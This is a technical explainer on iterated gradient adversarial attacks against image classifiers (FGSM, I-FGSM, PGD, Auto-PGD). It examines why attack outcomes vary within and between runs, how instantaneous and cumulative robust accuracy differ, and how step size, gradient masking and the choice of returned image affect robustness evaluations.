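# Why iterated gradient attacks on image classifiers succeed in one run and fail in another

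## How an iterated gradient attack works and what can vary

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The altered picture usually looks the same as the original to a person. Researchers make adversarial examples mainly to measure how easily a classifier fails, and they often use an iterated gradient attack. This attack calculates which small change to each pixel would increase the classifier's error, changes every pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats the process.

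Papers tend to report the outcome as a single percentage, which hides a good deal of variation. A network can mislabel an image at the tenth step and label it correctly again at the twentieth. A second run from a different starting point can fail where the first succeeded, and adding a little noise to a finished adversarial image can stop it from working.

### Logits, loss and margin

The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so it is near zero when that probability is near one and grows as the probability falls. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed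 and adjusts the image's pixels to raise it. The attack uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel.

The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. The label is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. Loss and margin usually move in opposite directions, but not always. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees the right label and a loss above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, the loss can rise while the label goes from wrong back to right. For example, probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15, with the correct class first, give a wrong label and a loss of 0.92, while 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 give the right label and a loss of 1.02.

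### The three update rules

All the attacks here work within a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel. The images within this budget form a box centred on the original image.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Write x for the image, y for its correct label and J for the loss:

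x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

The sign function discards the size of each pixel's gradient and keeps only its direction, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this one step at ε = 0.25 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%. FGSM was a by-product of an argument that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) later warned in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that FGSM was not designed as a strong test of a network and should not be the only one used.

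In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied the same step many times with a smaller step size α. They called this the basic iterative method, which is also commonly called I-FGSM.

x(0) = x

x(k+1) = clip( x(k) + α · sign(∇J(x(k), y)) )

The attack recomputes the network's gradient at every step. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, clipping moves it back to the edge of the budget. Clipping also keeps pixels within the valid brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues worked on the 0–255 scale with α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 20 steps for ε = 16. They chose this rule heuristically, to let the attack reach the edge of the budget while limiting the computation. The iterated attack fooled Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, more often than FGSM did for budgets below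 48. They noted that none of their methods guarantees a wrong label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the version that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard. "Projection" means moving a point that has left the budget to the nearest point inside it, which for a box-shaped budget is the same as clipping. PGD uses the update above but starts from a uniformly random point x(0) in the box instead of the original image. Carlini and colleagues call the two methods nearly identical apart from this random start, and advise against counting them as two separate tests. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

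### What the person running the attack decides

Users of PGD in the software library *Torchattacks* (2020) set the budget ε, the step size, the number of steps and whether to start at random. These values differ between papers. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) evaluates networks with 20 steps of 0.25ε and three random starts. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a training method, uses 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 8/255 and five starts.

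Too few steps can make a network look much safer than it is. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues, 2018) reports PGD attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image network, using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At ε = 16/255, the network still labelled 31.2% of test images correctly after 7 steps, but only 7.8% after 20. To detect this problem, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack's success rate no longer rises.

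The attack's goal can also vary. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label and increases the loss of the correct class, as in the formulas above. A targeted attack fixes the wrong label in advance and decreases the loss of that label, so the plus sign before α becomes a minus. Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network gave the lowest probability, since on a dataset with many similar classes an untargeted attack may only turn one breed of sled dog into another. The loss function can vary too. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, point out that PGD with cross-entropy often overestimates a network's robustness, and some attacks use a loss based on differences between logits instead.

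Finally, the attacker's access to the network can vary. A white-box attack uses the gradients of the network it is tested on. A transfer attack computes the image on one network and tests it on another, which usually works less well. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

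### When to stop, and what to count

The update rules don't specify when the attack ends. It can run for a fixed number of steps and return the last image, whatever its label, or it can check the label after every step and return the first image that the network misclassifies.

Implementations of an attack can differ in which image they return. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the last image even when it was not adversarial, discarding adversarial images found earlier in the run. They call this a "silent success" and propose that the code keep the best image found during the run.

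Continuing past the first wrong label can still be worthwhile, because an image returned at that point may have barely crossed the decision boundary. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) gives evidence from a different attack, one that alters a limited number of pixels by a large amount. The original algorithm stopped when it reached its target class, but a modified version had to continue until it had altered a set share of the pixels. Raising that share from 7.14% to 28.57% increased the average rate of transfer to other networks from 14.70% to 55.53%.

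The stopping rule also decides what the final percentage means. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the attack. Measured at step k of a run, it splits in two:

- instantaneous accuracy, the share of images that carry their original label at step k;
- cumulative accuracy, the share that have kept their original label at every step up to k.

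Running an attack for a fixed number of steps and returning the last image gives the instantaneous figure, while stopping at the first wrong label gives the cumulative one. The cumulative figure is never higher than the instantaneous one, and the gap between them equals the share of images whose label became wrong during the attack but was correct again at the last step.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that end up with a wrong label. Many papers count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, but Carlini and colleagues note that this varies. At ε = 8/255, the ResNet-50 of Sanyal and colleagues classified 95.4% of clean images correctly and 31.0% after 20 attack steps. If the images it got wrong at the start stayed wrong, the attack succeeded on 67.5% of the images initially classified correctly, while 69.0% of all images ended up wrong. The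 difference is small here but grows as clean accuracy falls. With several random starts, researchers must also choose whether to average accuracy over runs or count an image as robust only if it survives all of them. The second method gives a lower robust accuracy whenever an image survives some runs but not others.

### Along the run, between runs, after the run

Instability along a run means that the predicted label changes more than once during the attack. Even with the starting point, network and settings fixed, the outcome depends on the step at which the label is checked.

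Instability between runs means that one complete attack on an image succeeds and another on the same image fails. The runs may use different random starts, or the second may target a network of the same design retrained from scratch. The network itself may also use random numbers, or the hardware may add the same numbers in a different order.

After the attack has produced its final image, someone may add noise to it, photograph it or show it to another network. Kurakin and colleagues measured how often transforming the image undoes the attack. They took the images that the network classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, and defined the "destruction rate" as the fraction that it classified correctly again after the transformation.

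A reported failure can be any of these. If the network labels an image correctly after 20 steps, it may have done so at every step, or it may have mislabelled the image at step 12.

### A case where nothing wobbles

As a simple example, a linear classifier assigns a three-pixel image to one of two classes. Its score is 2 times the first pixel, minus the second, plus 0.5 times the third, plus a constant. A positive score gives the correct class, so the score serves as the margin. The image starts with a score of 0.3, the budget is ε = 0.1 and the step size is α = 0.025. The pixel values are far enough inside the valid range that only the budget limits how far they can change.

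The loss rises as the score falls, so the gradient of the loss is a negative multiple of the weight vector (2, −1, 0.5), and its signs are (−, +, −) at every point. Each step lowers the first and third pixels by 0.025 and raises the second by 0.025, which lowers the score by 0.025 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.0875. The table shows one run from the original image and one from the worst starting point, the corner of the budget where the score is highest.

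| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the original image | 0.3 | 0.2125 | 0.125 | 0.0375 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| From the worst corner | 0.65 | 0.5625 | 0.475 | 0.3875 | 0.3 | 0.2125 | 0.125 | 0.0375 | −0.05 |

When the attack starts from the original image, the label flips at step 4. By then every pixel has moved by the full 0.1 and clipping cancels any further movement, so the label stays flipped however long the attack runs.

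A random start changes the path but not the endpoint. Every step moves each pixel in the same fixed direction until it reaches the edge of the budget. That distance is at most 2ε, the full width of the box, so every run reaches the same corner within 2ε/α = 8 steps, with the same score of −0.05. The attack succeeds if ε times the sum of the absolute weights is greater than the original image's score (here 0.35 against 0.3). Goodfellow and colleagues made the same point about logistic regression, the standard linear two-class model, where FGSM is exact because it finds the worst point in the budget in a single step.

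Even in this model, only about 40% of uniformly random starts flip the label when the attack runs for just four steps. So short runs may disagree only because they had too few steps.

The number of classes matters too, because with three classes the loss can have two peaks even when every logit is linear. Take one pixel whose change, t, can range from −0.1 to 0.1. The correct class has a constant logit of 1, and the other two have logits of 12t and −8t. At t = 0.1 the first of these reaches 1.2, so the attack succeeds. At t = −0.1 the second reaches only 0.8, so the attack fails. Cross-entropy is lowest at about t = −0.02 and rises towards both ends of the range, so a run that starts below that point moves to t = −0.1 and stays there.

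With two classes and exact arithmetic, the linear model can't produce instability along a run or between runs that have had time to finish. A gradient that changes sign along the way, randomness in the network, or rounding in the arithmetic could cause it. Instability after the run can occur even in the linear model. The finished image is only 0.05 beyond the boundary, and moving each pixel back by 0.015 restores the correct label. The attack's full change to the pixels can also fail on another linear classifier. With weights (2, 1, 0.5) and the same starting score of 0.3, it leaves the score at 0.15, so the label is still correct.

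Real networks are close enough to linear for FGSM to work often, but the linear baseline does not describe them accurately. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces. The original image and its FGSM counterpart lay on different pieces, and the networks were markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which cannot happen in the two-class linear model.

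A network's gradients can also give an attack little useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby, a condition called gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* used the term for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, and showed that images computed on a substitute network could still fool such a model.

Obfuscated gradients are common enough to be a plausible cause whenever an iterated attack fails. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on them. The warning signs they list include a single-step attack that outperforms an iterated one, and random sampling that finds adversarial examples the gradient attack missed.

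## An adversarial image that becomes correctly classified again during the attack

Sanyal and colleagues came across instability within an attack run while trying to explain two of their results that seemed to conflict. They measured how far an attack must change an image to fool a network by dividing the length of the change by the length of the original image, treating both as vectors of pixel values. In one experiment the attack ran for a fixed number of steps, and in the other it stopped as soon as the network gave a wrong label. The attack that stopped early changed the images less and still fooled the network on more of them. Stopping early keeps the change small, but doesn't by itself explain the higher success rate. They proposed that the fixed-length attack found adversarial images and then kept changing them until the network classified them correctly again, and they tested this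 directly in an appendix.

The network in that test was a ResNet trained with a low-rank regularizer, the method their paper introduces. A ResNet turns each image into a list of internal values before it computes the logits. The list has 512 values in a ResNet-18 and 2,048 in the deeper ResNet-50. The regularizer adds a training penalty that pushes these lists towards a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions. An extra matrix, with rank capped at 100, is trained to reproduce the internal values, and its error is the penalty. A second penalty prevents the network from shrinking all the values towards zero, which would make the first penalty meaninglessly small. The matrix is not used for prediction, and the training set contained no adversarial images.

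### Two ways of counting

Write yᵢ(k) for the label that the network gives to image i after k steps of the attack, and m for the number of images. The bracket [ … ] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false. Sanyal and colleagues defined instantaneous accuracy as

a_I(k) = 1 − (1/m) · Σᵢ [ yᵢ(k) ≠ yᵢ(0) ]

and cumulative accuracy as

a_C(k) = 1 − (1/m) · Σᵢ max over j = 1, …, k of [ yᵢ(j) ≠ yᵢ(0) ]

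The maximum in the second formula becomes 1 when the label first changes and stays 1 afterward. Both formulas compare the label with the network's label at step 0, not with the true label. If the network misclassified an image at step 0 and the attack corrects the label, that image counts as a loss of accuracy. This affects few images on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy is around 95%.

The table below is an invented example with five images and six steps. A tick means the classifier gives the image its original label at that step, and a cross means it gives a different label.

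| Image | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| B | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| C | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| E | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Instantaneous accuracy | 100% | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cumulative accuracy | 100% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% |

At step 4, images B and D have a changed label, so instantaneous accuracy is 1 − 2/5 = 60%. Image C has its original label back, but it was wrong at steps 2 and 3, so cumulative accuracy is 1 − 3/5 = 40%. An attack that runs for all six steps and returns the last image fools the network on B and D only. If it had stopped at the first error, it would have fooled the network on B, C, D and E. A three-step attack would have fooled it on three images, one more than the six-step attack.

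Instantaneous accuracy stays at 60% from step 4 onwards, even though the labels of D and E both change at step 5 and again at step 6, because the changes cancel out. So a flat accuracy curve doesn't show that the individual labels have stopped changing.

### What the two curves showed

Sanyal and colleagues plotted both accuracies for their regularized ResNet with a step size of α = 0.01 and a maximum perturbation of ε = 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that maximum is about 25/255, which is larger than any in their main results. A pixel that starts at its original value needs ten steps in the same direction to reach the limit of ε.

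The instantaneous accuracy went up as well as down. Overall, it fell more slowly than the cumulative accuracy and appeared to level off at a much higher value. Some images that had already fooled the network therefore got their original label back as the attack continued. Sanyal and colleagues concluded that an attack with a fixed number of steps is "significantly weaker" than one that stops at the first success.

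Part of that conclusion follows from the definitions, since cumulative accuracy can never exceed instantaneous accuracy, but the experiment shows that the gap can be large. It also casts some doubt on the paper's main accuracy figures, which come from PGD attacks of up to 7 or 20 steps. If those attacks returned the last image even when it was correctly classified, the figures are too high by the fraction of images that were misclassified at an earlier step but correctly classified at the last.

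### A target that changes at every step

One possible cause is the attack itself. Sanyal and colleagues drew the curves for two attacks, plain I-FGSM and a targeted version that aims at the least likely class. Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced the targeted version, picked this class once, from the original image, whereas Sanyal and colleagues' formula recomputes it at every step from the current image. Once a step has made the target more likely, another class may become the least likely. The next step then aims at that class and may undo the previous step.

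A one-pixel example shows how this can bring back the correct label. Let t be the change to the pixel, starting at 0, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. The logit is always 0 for the correct class, "cat", −0.3 + 40t for "dog", and −0.2 − 20t for "truck".

1. At t = 0 the lowest logit is dog's, at −0.3. The attack targets dog and moves to t = 0.01.
2. Dog's logit is now 0.1, so the network labels the image "dog" and the attack has succeeded. Truck has dropped to −0.4 and is now the least likely class.
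3. The attack targets truck and moves back to t = 0, where the label is "cat" again and dog is once more the least likely class.

The label alternates until the attack ends. After every even-numbered step, instantaneous accuracy on this image is 100%, but cumulative accuracy stays at 0% from step 1 onward. If dog were the fixed target, t would rise to 0.1, dog's logit would rise to 3.7, and the label would stay wrong. Plain I-FGSM would also move to t = 0.1 here, because raising dog's logit increases the loss of "cat" faster than lowering truck's logit reduces it.

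The changing target can't be the whole explanation, because plain I-FGSM has no target and Sanyal and colleagues describe the same pattern for both attacks. Two other mechanisms could make an image correctly classified again under plain I-FGSM. Cross-entropy can rise while the predicted label goes from wrong back to right, as in the three-class probabilities of the previous section, and a step can be long enough to jump over a narrow region of wrong labels. The update rule prevents neither, because it doesn't include a check of the predicted label.

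The paper also gives inconsistent values for the step size α, which is 1 in the appendix that defines the attacks, following Kurakin and colleagues, and 0.01 in the appendix with the curves. Rerunning the targeted attack with the least likely class fixed at the start would show how much of the effect comes from the change of target.

### One network, perhaps with masked gradients

The only evidence is one figure with a panel for each attack. Both panels show a single regularized network, without repeated runs or error bars. The figure has no matching curves for the same ResNet trained without the regularizer, so it can't show whether ordinary networks behave this way or whether the regularizer causes it.

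There is some reason to suspect the regularizer, because Sanyal and colleagues worried that the low-rank structure might produce a form of gradient masking. They therefore also tested each regularized network with transfer attacks computed on an unregularized one. The table gives the accuracy of their regularized networks at ε = 20/255 after 20 steps. The CIFAR-100 networks sorted photographs into 20 broad classes.

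| Regularized network | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 15.7% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 29.8% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 10.8% | 20.4% |

A white-box attack should do at least as well as a transfer attack with the same budget, but for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 it did far worse. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 20/255 lowered accuracy under the white-box attack only from 78.5% to 76.6% after 20 steps, while accuracy under the transfer attack fell from 56.8% to 20.6%. The network's true robust accuracy at 20/255 is therefore at most 20.6%, and for at least 56% of the test images, an adversarial example existed within that budget but the white-box attack didn't return one. The transfer attack did better at all four budgets in the source table, after both 7 and 20 steps.

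Pintor and colleagues describe a flag in RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, that marks an evaluation as potentially flawed when a gradient-free attack lowers accuracy more than the gradient attacks do. They add that the flag won't catch every flawed evaluation, so a network that isn't flagged may still have masked gradients.

Masked gradients could plausibly make labels flip back. Even a pixel with a tiny, erratic gradient moves by a full step, so an attack on such a network may cross the decision boundary and then cross back. This is an inference from the accuracy table, though. Sanyal and colleagues present the white-box figures as evidence that their regularizer makes networks robust, not as a sign of masking.

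The figure also probably doesn't show the network with the suspicious numbers. Its caption doesn't give the ResNet's depth, but the two results that the appendix was meant to reconcile both came from ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The figure therefore more likely shows ResNet-18, which has no reversal under PGD.

Other measurements on the regularized ResNet-18 are mixed. Sanyal and colleagues recorded the relative change needed to fool it on more than 99% of images. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, needed a change of 0.17 with the network's own gradients but only 0.047 with those of the unregularized network, a clear reversal of the usual result. For I-FGSM the two values were almost equal (0.060 and 0.056), and for the least-likely-class attack the network's own gradients worked better (0.11 against 0.18). The figure uses these last two attacks,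 so the case for masking there is weak.

Another possible explanation for the 76.6% is that the white-box attack found adversarial images but moved away from them before step 20. In that case, the gradients were useful and the attack merely returned the wrong image. The ResNet-50's cumulative accuracy would distinguish the two explanations, but Sanyal and colleagues don't report it. A value near 76% would mean that the attack rarely found an adversarial image, and a value near 20% would mean that it often found one and then moved away from it.

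### Keeping the best image

An attack can easily avoid losing an adversarial image by keeping the best image of the run, as Pintor and colleagues propose. This adds very little computation, since the attack already has to run the network on each new image to get the gradient. They suggest wrapping existing attack code in a function that keeps track of the best image.

"Best" here means the image that scores best on the attack's own loss among those that fool the network. The attack has to check the label before comparing losses, because the image with the highest cross-entropy isn't always misclassified. Stopping at the first misclassified image would give the same success rate. In the invented table, either rule would succeed on four images instead of two.

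Pintor and colleagues found a related fault in AutoAttack, a widely used package of attacks. When AutoAttack finds no adversarial image, it returns the original. This is harmless when the images are tested on the network that was attacked, but it distorts transfer experiments, which test them on a second network, because an altered image that failed on the first network might still have fooled the second.

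To detect lost adversarial images, they defined an indicator that equals 1 for an image when the final point of the attack is not adversarial but an earlier point was, and 0 otherwise. In the invented table, it would be 1 for C and E. Among images that the network classified correctly at the start, the share with a value of 1 equals the gap between instantaneous and cumulative accuracy at the last step. Sanyal and colleagues plotted the same gap for different networks.

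Pintor and colleagues repeated the original PGD evaluations of several published defences on 100 test images each. Two of them lost many adversarial images:

- k-winners-take-all, a network that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so that its output can jump after a tiny change to the image. The original evaluation gave a robust accuracy of 67%, and the indicator was 1 for 23% of images.
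- A defence that applies random transformations to each image before classifying it. Its robust accuracy was 32%, and the indicator was 1 for 33% of images.

The accuracies fell to 9% and 0% after Pintor and colleagues made three corrections at once. They kept the best image, ran more steps, and averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the image (2,000 for k-winners-take-all) to smooth the gradient. So their results don't show how much of the drop came from keeping the best image.

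Subtracting the indicator from the accuracy doesn't give the answer either. For the random transformations, 33% of images supposedly ended with the correct label after the attack had succeeded earlier, but only 32% ended with the correct label at all. The most likely reason is that this classifier can give the same image different labels on different calls.

Adversarial images don't flip back in every iterated attack on every network. Pintor and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD against an ordinary Wide-ResNet and against a network trained on adversarial examples. The indicator stayed at 0 for both, meaning that no adversarial images were lost. Robust accuracy was 0% for the first network and 48% for the second.

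The two defences where adversarial images became correctly classified again also have a loss that is rough on a very small scale. Pintor and colleagues sampled 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 of an image and measured how much the loss varied among them. For both defences it varied by 10% or more around each of the ten images they checked, while the ordinary and the adversarially trained network passed this test. This fits the idea that labels flip back where the loss is rough, though two defences are limited evidence. Running the same check on the low-rank ResNet would show whether its loss is rough in the same way.

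### Has anyone repeated the measurement?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have plotted the two accuracies side by side on other networks. Some recent work comes close to this comparison and suggests the question still matters in practice.

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that the standard PGD code in three major libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) still doesn't check for success during the run. Their version stops as soon as the image is misclassified. It also stops when the attack returns to a point it has already visited, because from there it can only repeat itself. They tested it on 12 networks built to resist attacks, with a step size of ε/4 and up to 1,000 steps per image.

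When the attack succeeded, the median number of steps to the first error was three for eleven of the networks and two for the other. The attacks started from the original image, so after three steps no pixel had changed by more than three quarters of the budget. On these images, an attack that runs for a fixed 20 or 1,000 steps therefore takes most of its steps after the first error, which gives the labels many chances to flip back.

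How often that happens is unknown, because the ordinary PGD attack that Doldo and colleagues used for comparison also seems to have stopped at the first misclassification. On one ImageNet network, it took 29.11 million steps in total. That matches 1,000 steps for each of the roughly 29,075 images it failed to fool, plus an average of about 3.6 for each of the 9,665 or so it fooled. Running all 1,000 steps on every image would have taken about 38.7 million.

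An older table is weak evidence against a general effect. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) gives the accuracy of 15 MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks after 1, 10, 100 and 200 steps of PGD. Accuracy never rises from one step count to the next, and each network's accuracy is identical at 100 and 200 steps. But four widely spaced counts could easily miss a temporary rise, and some images may have become correctly classified again while others became misclassified. If the attack kept the best image it had found, accuracy could not have risen.

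The closest recent study is *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, which recorded the complete PGD path of 3,000 correctly classified images for each of three small networks. The networks classified Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The study reports the first step at which each image was misclassified. On the network with ordinary training, most images were first misclassified at step one, while on a network trained against attacks at ε = 0.1, the first misclassifications were spread over the run.

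Those first-failure steps determine the cumulative accuracy at every step, since an image counts as robust only until its first failure. They don't show how the image is classified after that, so they can't give the instantaneous accuracy. The average loss rose and then levelled off on all three networks, but this can happen even if some images regain their correct label. The recorded paths include the image at every step, so counting the correct labels at each step would give the instantaneous accuracy.

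## Step size and oscillation around a loss peak

An iterated attack can also lose an adversarial example it has already found if its steps are too long. Ordinary gradient ascent multiplies the gradient by a constant, so its steps shrink near a peak of the loss, where the gradient approaches zero. I-FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so they move a pixel by the full step size α even if the peak is closer than that. The attack therefore overshoots the peak, turns back and overshoots again.

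*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) treats the sign step as an ordinary gradient step divided by the gradient's size. It notes that this scaling can prevent convergence even on convex problems, where gradient methods are normally reliable.

Using only the sign of the gradient helps in short attacks because pixels with small gradients move as far as the others. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) found that after seven iterations, 86.9% of pixels had reached the edge of the budget with the sign, compared with 59.1% with the raw gradient, which left many pixels unmoved. The paper's own attack beat PGD with only 70.6% of pixels at the edge, so having more pixels there does not always make an attack stronger.

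### A peak that falls between two steps

An invented example with one pixel shows how a fixed step can make success depend on when the attack ends. Let t be the change to the pixel, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. The loss has a single peak at t = 0.013 and falls evenly on both sides. The classifier's label is wrong only when t is between 0.009 and 0.017.

1. At t = 0 the loss rises with t, so the attack moves to 0.01, where the label is wrong.
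2. The peak is still 0.003 ahead. The attack moves a full step to 0.02, where the label is correct again.
3. The peak is now behind, so the attack moves back to 0.01.

From here the attack alternates between 0.01 and 0.02. It succeeds if it ends after an odd number of steps and fails if it ends after an even number. The table compares this with an attack that halves its step size each time. A cross marks a wrong label.

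| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 0 | 0.01 ✗ | 0.02 | 0.01 ✗ | 0.02 | 0.01 ✗ | 0.02 |
| Halving step | 0 | 0.01 ✗ | 0.015 ✗ | 0.0125 ✗ | 0.0138 ✗ | 0.0131 ✗ | 0.0128 ✗ |

Keeping the best image would make the fixed-step attack succeed here, but not if the peak were at 0.015. The classifier would then give wrong labels only between 0.011 and 0.019, and the attack would still alternate between 0.01 and 0.02, both outside that range. The halving attack would reach 0.015 on its second step.

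A shorter fixed step also works. Once the attack starts to alternate, its two points lie on either side of the peak and within α of it, so a step of 0.004 or less keeps the label wrong from then on. With α = 0.004 and the peak back at 0.013, the attack alternates between 0.012 and 0.016. However, it needs three steps to reach its first wrong label instead of one.

Halving the step size at every step can fail too. The steps 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on never add up to more than 0.02, so the attack can't reach a peak at 0.028. The fixed-step attack would get a wrong label in that case on its third step. A good schedule keeps the steps long until the attack is near a peak, and then shortens them.

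### Cycles on real networks

Attacks on real networks fall into cycles too. Doldo and colleagues, whose version of PGD stops when it revisits a point, often saw cycles on images where the attack failed to fool the classifier. Many of the cycles had length two. Cycles of four or more steps were much more common on the small CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images than on the larger ImageNet images.

All the cycles they saw were on the edge of the budget, which they suggest is because the attack is moving toward a loss peak outside it. For some pixels, the gradient keeps pointing outward and clipping holds them at the edge. Other pixels have their best value inside the allowed range and jump back and forth across that value, as in the one-pixel example.

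On a CIFAR-10 network, they compared the gradient's signs at successive steps using cosine similarity, which is 1 when all signs agree and −1 when all are opposite. It settled near 0.7, so about 15% of the signs flipped at every step, which gives an idea of how many pixels jump. Signs two steps apart agreed completely, as they must in a cycle of length two.

Doldo and colleagues' attack stops at the first wrong label, so their cycles contain only correct labels and can't be used to measure how often a label alternates between wrong and correct. These cycles resemble the version of the example with the peak at 0.015, where the attack steps over the wrong labels. A shorter step might still find an adversarial example, so a cycle doesn't prove that the image is robust.

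*WITCHcraft* (2019) tries to prevent cycles by drawing a separate random step length, between zero and twice the nominal step, for each pixel at each iteration. Other attacks shorten their steps on a schedule. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes one schedule that cuts the step tenfold at two set points and another that lowers it smoothly from 2ε to zero. The 2025 paper on adaptive matrices proposes using AdaGrad, which divides each gradient by a running total of past gradients. If a pixel's gradient stays about the same size, its k-th step is α/√k.

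### Auto-PGD

The main experiment on step size comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They attacked four networks trained to resist attacks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10, using 1,000 test images, 1,000 iterations and seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss soon levelled off for all but the smallest step sizes, which didn't give better results in the end.

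Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack didn't shorten its step at the last checkpoint, and its best loss has not improved since.

Whenever the attack halves the step size, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. Each move also carries over part of the previous one, a technique called momentum.

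The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the planned iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6%. In a 100-step attack, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Halving the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints would reduce it to ε/64.

In the one-pixel example with the peak at 0.013, only half of the alternating steps raise the loss, so the first condition would halve the step. A longer cycle of three small rises and one large fall would meet the 75% threshold, so the first condition would leave the step unchanged. The second condition detects this cycle because the best loss never improves.

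Auto-PGD reached a higher average loss than every fixed-step attack, whether it had 25 iterations or 1,000, and almost always a lower robust accuracy. With more iterations, its loss rose more slowly at first, because it kept its long steps for longer, but ended higher. Croce and Hein plotted the best result found so far, so a run kept credit for adversarial images that it later lost. The fixed-step attacks therefore did worse because they failed to find equally strong adversarial images, not because they found them and then lost them.

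### How much the step size matters

Croce and Hein then compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step attacks on 43 networks, giving each attack 100 iterations and five random starts. The fixed-step attacks used steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of these six variants on 32 of the 43 networks.

Auto-PGD gained little on average over the strongest single variant, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. Average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the variant. Changing the loss to the negative of the margin made more difference, lowering these averages to 49.46% and 50.42%.

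The average hides large differences between networks. This table shows the robust accuracy (%) of five networks under cross-entropy attacks. The fixed-step columns are for PGD without momentum.

| Network | ε/10 | ε/4 | 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.9 | 44.8 | 46.5 | 44.6 |
| Fast adversarial training, MNIST | 87.2 | 87.4 | 90.2 | 84.7 |
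| Ensemble of three ResNet-20s, CIFAR-10 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 17.2 | 3.5 |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 67.4 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| Restricted hidden space, CIFAR-10 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Step size barely affects the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network under attack. For the ensemble, a step of 2ε leaves accuracy almost three times as high as a step of ε/4, but for the last two networks, the longest step lowers accuracy far more than the shorter ones.

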